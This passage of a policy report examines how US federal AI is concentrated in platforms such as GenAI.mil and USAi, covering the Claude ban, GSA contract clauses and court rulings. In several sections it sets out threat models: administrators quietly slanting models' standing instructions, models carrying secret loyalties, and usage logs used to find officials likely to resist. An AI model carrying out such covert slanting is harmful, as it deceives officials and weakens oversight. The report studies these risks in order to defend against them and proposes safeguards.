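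OMB could fix much of this by requiring every entry to name the model and its version, the cloud host, any company or agency that provides access, and the organisation whose staff can change the system's instructions. The consolidated lists of commercial products would need the same details. The DOE list already gives estimated license counts, which would help show how widely each product has spread. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies could give these details to Congress in classified form, since a public map of shared weak points would also help attackers. Congress would probably have to change the law, because the Defense Department is exempt from some of the reporting rules. GAO left the department out of its review of the inventories for that reason.

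With that information, auditors could count how many systems each supplier, host and administrator could alter. If none could alter more than a few percent of the government's police and military AI, the 0.24 percent in the example would be closer to the truth. If one could alter most of it, the number of agencies would be a poor measure of how hard that AI is to capture.

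## What GenAI.mil and USAi place under one administrator

Two platforms have put a growing share of the government's everyday AI under central administration. GenAI.mil serves the Defense Department, and GSA's USAi mainly serves civilian agencies. Each gives staff access to models from several competing companies through one system.

When an Army logistics officer asks a model to summarise a regulation, a typical platform first checks who she is and which models she may use. It adds standing instructions that tell the model how to behave, then sends them with her question to the cloud server where the model runs. It records the question and the answer. It may also let her save the task as an agent, a customised assistant that colleagues can reuse. An administrator with enough access can lock her out, remove a model, rewrite the standing instructions, read the log or disable the agent.

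Many of the systems a faction would want are outside these platforms. Weapons, intelligence databases and the software officials use to decide benefit or immigration cases generally have their own accounts and administrators. GSA runs the face matching in Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, separately from its chatbot. Agencies also keep their own budgets, and the developers of most of the models still control the weights.

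### How GenAI.mil became the military's default

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first of several planned models, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). "War Department" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to log in and start using the platform immediately.

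A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers that day. A senior Army official and colleagues wondered whether hackers had sent it until they saw Hegseth's memo and videos, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Pentagon could evidently put a message on many desktops before staff knew whether it was genuine. In Forethought's scenario, plotters exploit the same weakness when they hack the military's favorite AI adviser.

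By early February 2026, five of the six service branches had made GenAI.mil their standard AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The exception was the Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton. Its members could reportedly access GenAI.mil too.

The services had previously used tools such as NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and AskSage, which were authorised to handle sensitive military data, some of it classified. The Air Force decided to retire NIPRGPT, and the Navy made GenAI.mil the "mandated platform" for all its users. The Army adopted GenAI.mil but let staff keep using its existing models.

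These decisions added little to the defense secretary's power, because the secretary could already command the people who ran the older tools. They matter more for a plotter without that authority, who may now need to infiltrate one team instead of several. The Army's remaining models and Ask Hamilton would still give some personnel a second source if GenAI.mil's answers began to look wrong.

### How many people use it

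News reports have mixed up several measures of GenAI.mil's use. In February, a Pentagon official counted "1.1 million unique users" to date. In June, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) then reported 1.5 million daily users. Later that month, CDAO (2026) announced that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform, which would include anyone who had tried it once.

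Daily use was probably much lower than Michael's remark implied. By late May, 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That averages about 44 prompts per user over more than five months, or roughly two a week.

At the start of September, the department reported 1.7 million users. Later that month, a senior official gave a weekly count of more than 2 million (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The weekly count is more informative because it leaves out people who tried the platform once and never came back, and it suggests that GenAI.mil has become a regular tool for much of the workforce.

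The increase came after ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August. Both are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon had planned to add Claude too, but fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use of the model. An official told Vincent the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier.

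### Agents and the search for policy

GenAI.mil is also taking over functions that used to be hosted separately. On 26 June, CDAO moved policy search to the platform from GAMECHANGER, a tool that holds more than 50,000 defense policy documents. CDAO expected more people to find the search there. In a revised announcement, CDAO (2026) said that GenAI.mil would integrate GAMECHANGER's data into its AI products, starting with Gemini Enterprise.

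An officer who doubts an order might use this search to check the rules. If an administrator had instructed the model to leave out certain passages, the officer would get a misleading answer from what looked like an official reference. The original documents would still exist, and military lawyers know many of them, so the deception would work best on people who had to decide quickly. This makes GenAI.mil the closest thing in the US government to the widely trusted adviser in Forethought's scenario, although believing a chatbot about a coup takes far more trust than asking it for help with a travel form.

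The platform also hosts agents that its users build. Personnel created 100,000 of them in about two weeks in spring 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. CDAO counted hundreds of thousands by June, though many probably do minor paperwork.

Officials use GenAI.mil to write reports that Congress requires. Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon research official, described a short-staffed team that used it for one such report and considered the result its best in five years. A biased standing instruction could therefore affect what Congress learns about the military as well as what military staff read.

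### The classified side

GenAI.mil handles unclassified work. Michael said in June that secret and top secret work runs on a specialised cloud with no connection to other systems. He described GenAI.mil's typical user as "the average employee" rather than a warfighter in Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. He said target lists were still being drawn up "independent of AI", though AI could advise on when to strike.

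Advanced commercial models have nevertheless reached the more sensitive networks. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it ordered personnel to remove the company's products from all national security systems, which suggests that some of those systems were running Claude. Michael also said that every combatant command, the headquarters that direct military operations, had access to AI.

Someone who took over GenAI.mil would have no obvious route into those networks. But separate networks can share administrators. CDAO, which leads the rollout of GenAI.mil, also supports the Maven Smart System, which the military uses in combat operations. The Pentagon has not said in its announcements about GenAI.mil whether anyone has administrator accounts on both systems.

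The Pentagon has requested nearly $30 billion for fiscal 2027 to build AI supercomputers and modernise its computing infrastructure. Michael argued that the department cannot rely on commercial clouds alone. Running more of its own computers would protect the military from a disloyal cloud company, but would leave fewer outsiders able to notice or obstruct misuse.

### How USAi works

GSA built a chatbot for itself, then copied it for other agencies to create USAi. When the service launched in August 2025, GSA's AI chief, Zach Whitman, called it infrastructure for "the immediate term" and expected commercial products to replace it eventually, according to FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025). But more agencies have since adopted it. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reports that 15 agencies were using it in April 2026 and others were on a waiting list. By June, more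 than 25 agencies were using it, and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk (2026).

USAi gives each agency a chatbot, a console for managing users and costs, and an API through which the agency's own software can send requests to the models. GSA's *API Documentation* lists 27 language models from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, told a webinar that GSA handles "most of the boring work", including procurement and testing, so that agencies can start quickly. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Palmer is also standardising telemetry, the automatic records of how people use the system.

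GSA planned to charge fees for USAi from fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. It announced a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs" on its website around the start of September, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). In October, GSA confirmed on its *Partnerships* page that the free trial had ended, but said the rates were still to come.

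The fees affect who can restrain the platform. USAi had relied on a fund that receives money from both Congress and other agencies. An agency that pays for the service has more reason to ask whether it needs it, and can stop paying if it objects to how GSA runs it. But Congress has less leverage over a platform funded by fees, because withholding appropriations affects it less.

### Discounts without a shared platform

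An agency that buys a discounted product through OneGov can appoint its own administrators instead of joining a shared platform. The Treasury has its own installation of ChatGPT Enterprise, as the Department of the Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) describes. The health department planned for staff to reach ChatGPT through its own sign-in system (HHS, 2025). USAi's administrators have no role in arrangements like these.

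The 27-month agreement with OpenAI that began in October 2026 keeps this separation. It also replaced a flat fee with usage-based charges (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*).

That change should make actual use easier to measure. GSA's count of 3.5 million federal employees measures access, and some of them may never have opened a chatbot. Under the new agreement, an agency pays nothing if its staff don't use ChatGPT, so its bills will give a rough idea of how much they rely on it.

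### Where separate systems meet

Staff can upload material from their agencies' case-management systems to USAi, though the systems themselves aren't part of it. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, planned to test USAi on investigations of suspected misconduct. According to FHFA's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) USAi* (2026), models would summarise case files, identify relevant facts and help draft orders suspending people or firms from doing business with the companies FHFA regulates.

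FHFA staff would still make the decisions, but a platform administrator could influence how the model described a suspect by changing its standing instructions, without breaking into FHFA's records.

Agencies can also connect to USAi through its API, which supports large-scale data processing and can become part of their automated systems, according to FedTech (2025). Agencies that build on the API write their own standing instructions, so they are more independent of GSA than agencies that use the ready-made chatbot. They still depend on GSA for access, so an interruption could stop work in several agencies at once. GSA advises developers to include a way to shut down AI features quickly, but agencies also need a way to keep working without those features.

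### Several vendors behind one login

The two platforms consolidate some of the five layers of control much more than others:

| Layer of control | GenAI.mil | USAi |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The defense secretary can order the whole department to use it | Each agency decides whether to join, subject to its superiors and OMB's rules |
| Contracts and money | The Pentagon makes central agreements with developers | GSA arranges the models and charges agencies for them |
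| Platform | Five service branches share one portal | GSA runs the system, while each agency manages its own users and some settings |
| Model | Staff choose among Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | Agencies choose from GSA's menu |
| Data | Holds unclassified prompts, files and policy documents | Holds what staff enter or upload, with logs for each agency |

Having several models on one platform protects against some failures. If Gemini breaks down or Google raises its price, staff can switch to ChatGPT. They can also compare the two if they suspect a secret loyalty in one of them. Neither switching nor comparing helps if an administrator gives both models the same slanted instructions.

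GSA has published some of the standing instructions for USAi's chatbot. They require the model to be helpful, avoid knowingly making false statements, have no political preferences and "redirect" questions on polarising topics "quickly". These are reasonable rules for an office assistant, but an administrator could use the last one to justify making the chatbot avoid discussing whether an order is lawful. If GSA reaches its target, a single change to shared instructions could affect more than 85 agencies.

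GenAI.mil may be less unified than its single login suggests. OpenAI supplies a custom version of ChatGPT with safeguards in both the model and the platform, according to its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Gemini and Grok are also separate products. If each product has its own standing instructions and administrators, as it may, someone plotting to capture the system would have to alter all three. The Pentagon hasn't explained in its announcements how much the products share beyond the login.

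The developers' safeguards might block an openly illegal instruction, but a plotter could use a harmless-looking one, such as an instruction to keep summaries short and omit dissenting legal opinions. Any of the models would treat that as ordinary office guidance. Staff would probably notice a crude change that affected two million people, since many of them use similar chatbots at home. A subtle change that applied to one headquarters for a few hours would be much harder to detect.

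An administrator could also deny AI to particular people. A faction might keep the best models for itself and lock out inspectors or commanders who opposed it, creating the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. At present, most of those people could still write their own memos without AI. That would be harder if the colleagues who used to help them had left. Glassman said the Pentagon had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation program, and described GenAI.mil as a way to cope with the shortage.

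### Who can see and change what

In a June 2026 privacy assessment of its own staff's use of USAi, GSA (2026) describes several roles. Ordinary users see their own prompts and answers. Tenant administrators manage users and settings for one agency. Support staff can see troubleshooting logs and some conversations, and security staff can see audit logs. Platform administrators in GSA's IT office handle "platform-level operations".

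Platform administrators are the people most likely to be able to change settings for every agency. GSA's assessment doesn't define their powers in detail, state how many there are, or explain whether one can make a major change alone. It refers to a security plan and a process for controlling changes, so internal documents may contain the answers.

USAi logs users' prompts, answers, uploaded documents, locations and clicks. GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* says that each agency's administrator can see that agency's logs for a limited time, and that GSA's team "does not own or manage" them. But GSA runs the platform. Under its agreement, FHFA relied on GSA to delete FHFA's raw logs and user accounts after the trial, so at least some GSA staff were technically able to destroy another agency's evidence. FHFA also says stored data is encrypted through Amazon's key management service, but doesn't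 mention any keys that only FHFA controls.

A faction could use such logs to find people likely to resist. An official who asks a chatbot whether she may refuse an order leaves a record of the question, with her name and the time. GSA's assessment says that USAi is not a tool for employee surveillance and that GSA doesn't regularly retrieve information by name. It also lists reports that administrators can produce on individual users, including how often each one uses the system. GSA's *Console* page advertises a feature for tracking "key topics", though not necessarily for each user.

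Keeping logs only briefly limits this danger but makes misuse harder to investigate. GSA keeps its own staff's raw prompts and answers for 30 days and may keep redacted versions longer. In the humanities grants case, the court ruled 13 months after the cancellations, so under a 30-day rule the original prompts would have been deleted long before the ruling unless someone had exported them or ordered them preserved. An independent custodian could keep encrypted copies for longer and open them only with a court's permission.

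GSA's documents also seem to differ on what vendors can see. The trial policy tells users that model vendors cannot access prompts, answers or uploaded documents. The June assessment lists "AI Service Providers" among the recipients of prompts and answers because they need them to run the models, and it says contracts forbid training on government data. GSA may be distinguishing model developers from cloud hosts. That distinction is less clear for Google, which develops Gemini and also owns Vertex AI, a cloud service USAi uses.

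The Pentagon has disclosed much less about GenAI.mil. It says the platform has persistent chat histories, and OpenAI promises that ChatGPT data will stay in the government's environment. The announcements do not cover who can read those histories, how long the Pentagon keeps them or who can rewrite the standing instructions. When DefenseScoop asked how people were using the platform and what officials were doing about security and duplication concerns, it found the department "broadly unforthcoming."

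Two modest safeguards would help on both platforms. Officials could require two people from different offices to approve any change to instructions that affects more than one agency or service branch. They could also publish the standing instructions and a dated history of changes, omitting only details that would help attackers.

Agencies would still have little say over which models USAi offers. GSA promises to notify them when it removes one, as it did with Claude during the dispute with Anthropic, but not to ask them first.

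## Whether the White House can decide which AI models every agency uses

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and GSA removed it from USAi the same day. The order also covered agencies that had never joined USAi, including those that used Claude through a cloud company or another contractor's software. It is the clearest case so far of a president barring an AI model from the whole government. Civilian agencies complied within hours or days, well before any court acted. Requiring every agency to use a particular model would be much harder, and the order did not test whether a president could do that.

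### Rules that shape the choice of model

Two OMB memoranda from April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, leave the choice of model to each agency. Together they press agencies to adopt more AI, preferably American, but don't name a product. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

Trump went further on 23 July 2025 with an executive order on AI models' answers, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

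That December, OMB's director told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to write the principles into every new contract for a language model, and to amend old contracts where practicable before extending them. The guidance covers cabinet departments, the military departments and independent agencies. It exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it there too. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

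An agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how it trained and tested the model, guides for users, and a way to report bad answers. The agency may also ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. It should normally avoid demanding the model's weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

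Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor's own documents would be a poor way to find a secret loyalty, especially one the vendor had installed. The guidance also gives the White House less control than the order's title suggests. Each agency judges its own vendors, so a model one agency rejects as ideological can stay in use at another.

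### GSA's contract clause

GSA has centralized some of that judgment with a standard clause for AI contracts. It published the first draft on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, and Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) suggests that the draft resulted from the dispute.

That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use a model "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the model from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the ban targeted standing instructions, safety filters and usage restrictions. The law firm saw a conflict between the ban and the clause's requirement for truthful answers, because vendors often make a model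 refuse questions it cannot answer reliably.

Another provision would have required vendors, on request, to carry out new OMB directives on AI "to the maximum extent possible" during a contract. OMB could then have changed many vendors' duties with one memorandum, without any agency renegotiating its contracts.

GSA retreated from much of this after vendors objected. The June draft removed the license for any lawful purpose (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The draft instead limited the government to the purposes defined in each contract, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

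The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to the "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias or weakens a model's safeguards. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor is liable for the cost of removing the model only up to 25 percent of the affected order.

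The final clause gives the government a stronger right to suspend models. It can now do so "at any time", whereas the earlier drafts let it suspend a model until the vendor had fixed performance problems. The government can also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) that she did not know what the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use it to exclude content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor", but would have less room to do so than under the drafts.

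The right to suspend adds little to what a president could already do, since agencies can generally stop using a product they have bought. The right to test could matter more. An honest tester could use it to look for secret loyalties in a model. But if the test is vaguely defined, a vendor has a reason to adjust its model in advance to avoid failing, without anyone giving an order that a court could review.

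The clause binds companies that sell AI through GSA's contracts. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, those include the main catalogue and other contracts open to the whole government. The contracting officer decides whether to add the clause to existing contracts. It does not cover AI that contractors use only internally. GSA issued it as a deviation from its own procurement regulations. The memorandum that carries such deviations, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), is addressed to GSA's own contracting offices.

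An agency that buys AI under its own contract can therefore avoid the clause. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir argued GSA has no independent authority to make a rule for the whole government, and that other companies warned they might sell outside GSA. But if agencies move more of their purchases to GSA, the clause will cover more of the government's AI, even without a new law from Congress.

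### Why the government and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic had been a trusted government supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

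The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Hegseth argued that the president and his appointees should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He later added that Anthropic's executives had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction, and that one of them had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026)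 that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about a tool they depend on.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said the company had no objection to the operation Michael mentioned, and offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

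The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. This undercuts the fear that the company would interfere during an operation, and the government later shifted its argument to the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version. But it also means that the two restrictions were only promises, which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means or monitor directly.

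On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defense, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable.

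### How quickly agencies complied

Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, a Friday. He told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

| Days after the order | Event |
|---|---|
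| 0 | GSA removes Claude from USAi and its main catalogue; the Office of Personnel Management blocks access |
| 1 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refuses a request to authorise a Claude model |
| 3 | The Treasury announces that it is ending all use |
| 4 | Veterans Affairs suspends access |
| About 7 | Claude is no longer available on the Treasury's systems |
| 27 | A judge blocks the order |
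| 35 | GSA restores Claude |
| About 186 | The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude passes |

This is close to an ideal test of whether separate systems slow a president down, because the order went to many agencies at once and a court later found it unlawful. At least 13 civilian agencies had acted on it by the time of the injunction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that eight of them had ordered an end to their use of Claude, most within hours. They were the Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Five others had taken steps that the court did not consider final. Some of the agencies that Anthropic sued took no relevant action, but this doesn't show that they resisted, because they may have had no Claude to remove.

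Agencies on USAi lost Claude as soon as GSA switched it off, while the Treasury took about a week to remove it from the systems it administered itself. The judge took 27 days to rule, so neither arrangement would have preserved access until then.

Agencies gave different explanations for complying. GSA's head condemned "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". In an internal message, the State Department gave the reason as "[p]er POTUS", meaning on the president's instructions. Veterans Affairs suspended Claude "until further guidance is received", and the health department told staff to work out what depended on it and look for alternatives. None of the agencies whose messages the court quoted questioned the order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission complied even though the Supreme Court did not rule against job protection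 for such regulators until four months later.

Officials had little reason to resist, because other models were available and few people would risk their careers over a choice of software. The episode shows how quickly agencies follow an order of doubtful legality when it is easy to carry out. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an order to spy on the president's opponents.

The ban also affected institutions that the president does not command, because one of his agencies, GSA, controlled contracts that were open to them. GSA ended its OneGov agreement with Anthropic, which Congress and the courts could also use, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology*. States and cities also buy from the catalogue that dropped Claude. All of them could still go to Anthropic directly, but they lost a convenient route and the prices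 GSA had negotiated.

The military took longer to stop using Claude. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Claude was in use on classified networks, and Nextgov cited a report that replacing it across the government might take several months or longer. In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, though outsiders cannot easily check that on classified systems. The phase-out seems to have taken so long because Claude was deeply built into military software, not because the Pentagon was reluctant to obey. If so, integration slows down a ban but would not stop a commander from misusing the model in the meantime.

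### What the courts stopped

Judge Rita Lin's injunction of 26 March blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. GSA had removed Claude from its catalogue in less than a day. On 3 April, eight days after the injunction, it announced that it was restoring Claude and would offer the model in its own chatbot. But one of Anthropic's partners had already switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and the ruling did not require any agency to use Claude again.

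Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes, and Lin's injunction covered only the older one, so the Pentagon still had a legal basis for its own ban. Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, which refused on 8 April to suspend it. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) noted that the wider government ban stayed blocked. Civilian agencies could therefore use Claude while the Pentagon continued to remove it.

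On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond first. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin doubted that officials believed their own warnings. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract and written "I think we are very close here." By April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

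Lin rejected one claim that matters more for future presidents, Anthropic's argument that no law gave Trump the power to tell every agency to drop a company's products. She found that Anthropic had not shown this because it had cited the relevant statutes only in passing. She also left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully. The ruling therefore depended on why and how Trump had banned Claude. A president who gave a neutral reason, avoided insults and followed the required procedures might be able to defend a similar ban in court.

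The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The court found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution. The decision concerned only the Pentagon's actions under that law, so it did not revive Trump's order to civilian agencies.

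It may still help a president who wants to reach those agencies. The 2018 law gives the heads of executive agencies in general the power to exclude a risky supplier, so a president could ask each of them to make a separate finding. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary and others "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

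### A withdrawal that reached every user

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used a more powerful tool, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the episode that October and argued that the government now had a licensing system in practice.

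In February every agency had to remove Claude from its own systems. The June order went to the developer instead, so the models disappeared for all users at once without any agency having to act. Even a state governor with a separate contract, a separate cloud host and a loyal administrator would have lost them, so having many separate buyers offers no protection against an order that makes the developer stop supplying the models.

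Having several developers offers some protection, since users could turn to another company's models, though these would probably be less capable for some tasks. Copies that a developer no longer controls, such as open models that agencies have downloaded, would also be harder to recall.

An order withdrawing AI models from everyone would be of little use to a faction, because the faction would lose them too. It would help the faction far more if it exempted one office, which would then have the exclusive access to the best AI that Forethought warns about and could present the arrangement as a safety measure. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the Commerce Department to report every exemption to members of both parties within days.

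### Forbidding a model and imposing one

The White House can forbid a model more easily than it can impose one, because almost any one of the people who control a government AI system can block its use, while putting the system to a new use requires nearly all of them to cooperate.

Suppose that each agency has five officials who handle a White House order, and that each has a 90 percent chance of going along, independently of the others. If any one of them can carry out a ban, the chance that the ban fails is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five must cooperate to adopt a model, the chance of success is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Across 20 such agencies, the ban would almost certainly succeed everywhere, while only about 12 agencies would adopt the model. Real officials do not act independently, since they share superiors and watch what happens to colleagues who refuse, so the president's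 chances of imposing a model are probably better than this. Banning one would still be easier.

A president could try to impose a model by banning its competitors. GSA's price list has five suppliers of general-purpose models, so four bans would leave one. Each ban might eventually fail in court, but the first one imposed lasted nearly a month before a judge stopped it. Agencies might also respond by using less AI or by running open models themselves.

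Hegseth threatened to use a more direct method, the Defense Production Act. Using it would have tested whether the government can compel a company to supply a model on terms the company has rejected. Even a successful order might not have produced the tool he wanted. If Anthropic had trained Claude itself to refuse a task, someone would have had to retrain the model as well as change the contract. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, but Amodei had already offered to help, so that threat went untested too.

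The Pentagon has come closest to imposing AI on its staff, but its platform, GenAI.mil, took about nine months to reach two million weekly users and still lets them choose among models. At that pace, imposing one model on every civilian agency would probably take months, giving courts and Congress more time to respond than they had in February.

A president may not need to impose one model, however, if every remaining supplier has accepted the same terms. Anthropic was excluded for refusing to allow two uses that a faction would find valuable, and its competitors saw what happened. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Thirty-eight employees at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI openly. Several companies might keep selling separate models while quietly dropping the same restrictions.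 Agencies could then choose among suppliers, but none would offer those limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Researchers could look for this by comparing each developer's contracts from before and after February 2026, where the terms are public. They could also regularly ask the government and commercial versions of each model the same questions, including some about disputed political topics and about whether an official may refuse an unlawful order. If several companies' government versions changed in the same direction soon after a round of GSA testing, while their commercial versions did not, the White House would probably be influencing the models themselves. If both versions changed together, an ordinary update might be the cause, and researchers would need to question the companies' staff.

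The White House would directly test its power to impose a model if it ordered all agencies to move a particular kind of work, such as drafting benefit decisions, to that model by a fixed date. To comply, agencies would have to use the model, not just buy licenses. Usage-based bills would show whether staff had moved their work, and agency records would show whether security officials had withheld approval or chief AI officers had objected. The most informative cases would be officials who refused and kept their jobs, and agencies that reported full compliance while their bills barely changed.

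## Whether joining the armed services' networks creates one chain of control

The White House would struggle to put every civilian agency on one AI model, but the Pentagon is openly trying to put its commanders on one system. Its budget documents for fiscal 2027 describe moving command software "onto a single pane of glass" within a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The wider effort, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), aims to connect the sensors, data and commanders of all the armed services and of allies, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The U.S. Army's *Connecting the battlefield* describes it as a concept and a set of linked capabilities rather than one program.

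If CJADC2 gave one person working control of the Army, Navy and Air Force, keeping the services separate would do little to stop a coup.

### Why the services could not share what they saw

Each service bought radios, sensors and software to suit its own way of fighting. An Air Force drone and an Army rocket battery might both need a target's coordinates, but their equipment could store the coordinates in different formats and send them over different networks. Secrecy rules also limited sharing, since staff cannot freely copy data from a top secret network to a less secure one. These gaps came mostly from separate budgets and buying offices, not from a deliberate effort to have the services check one another against a coup.

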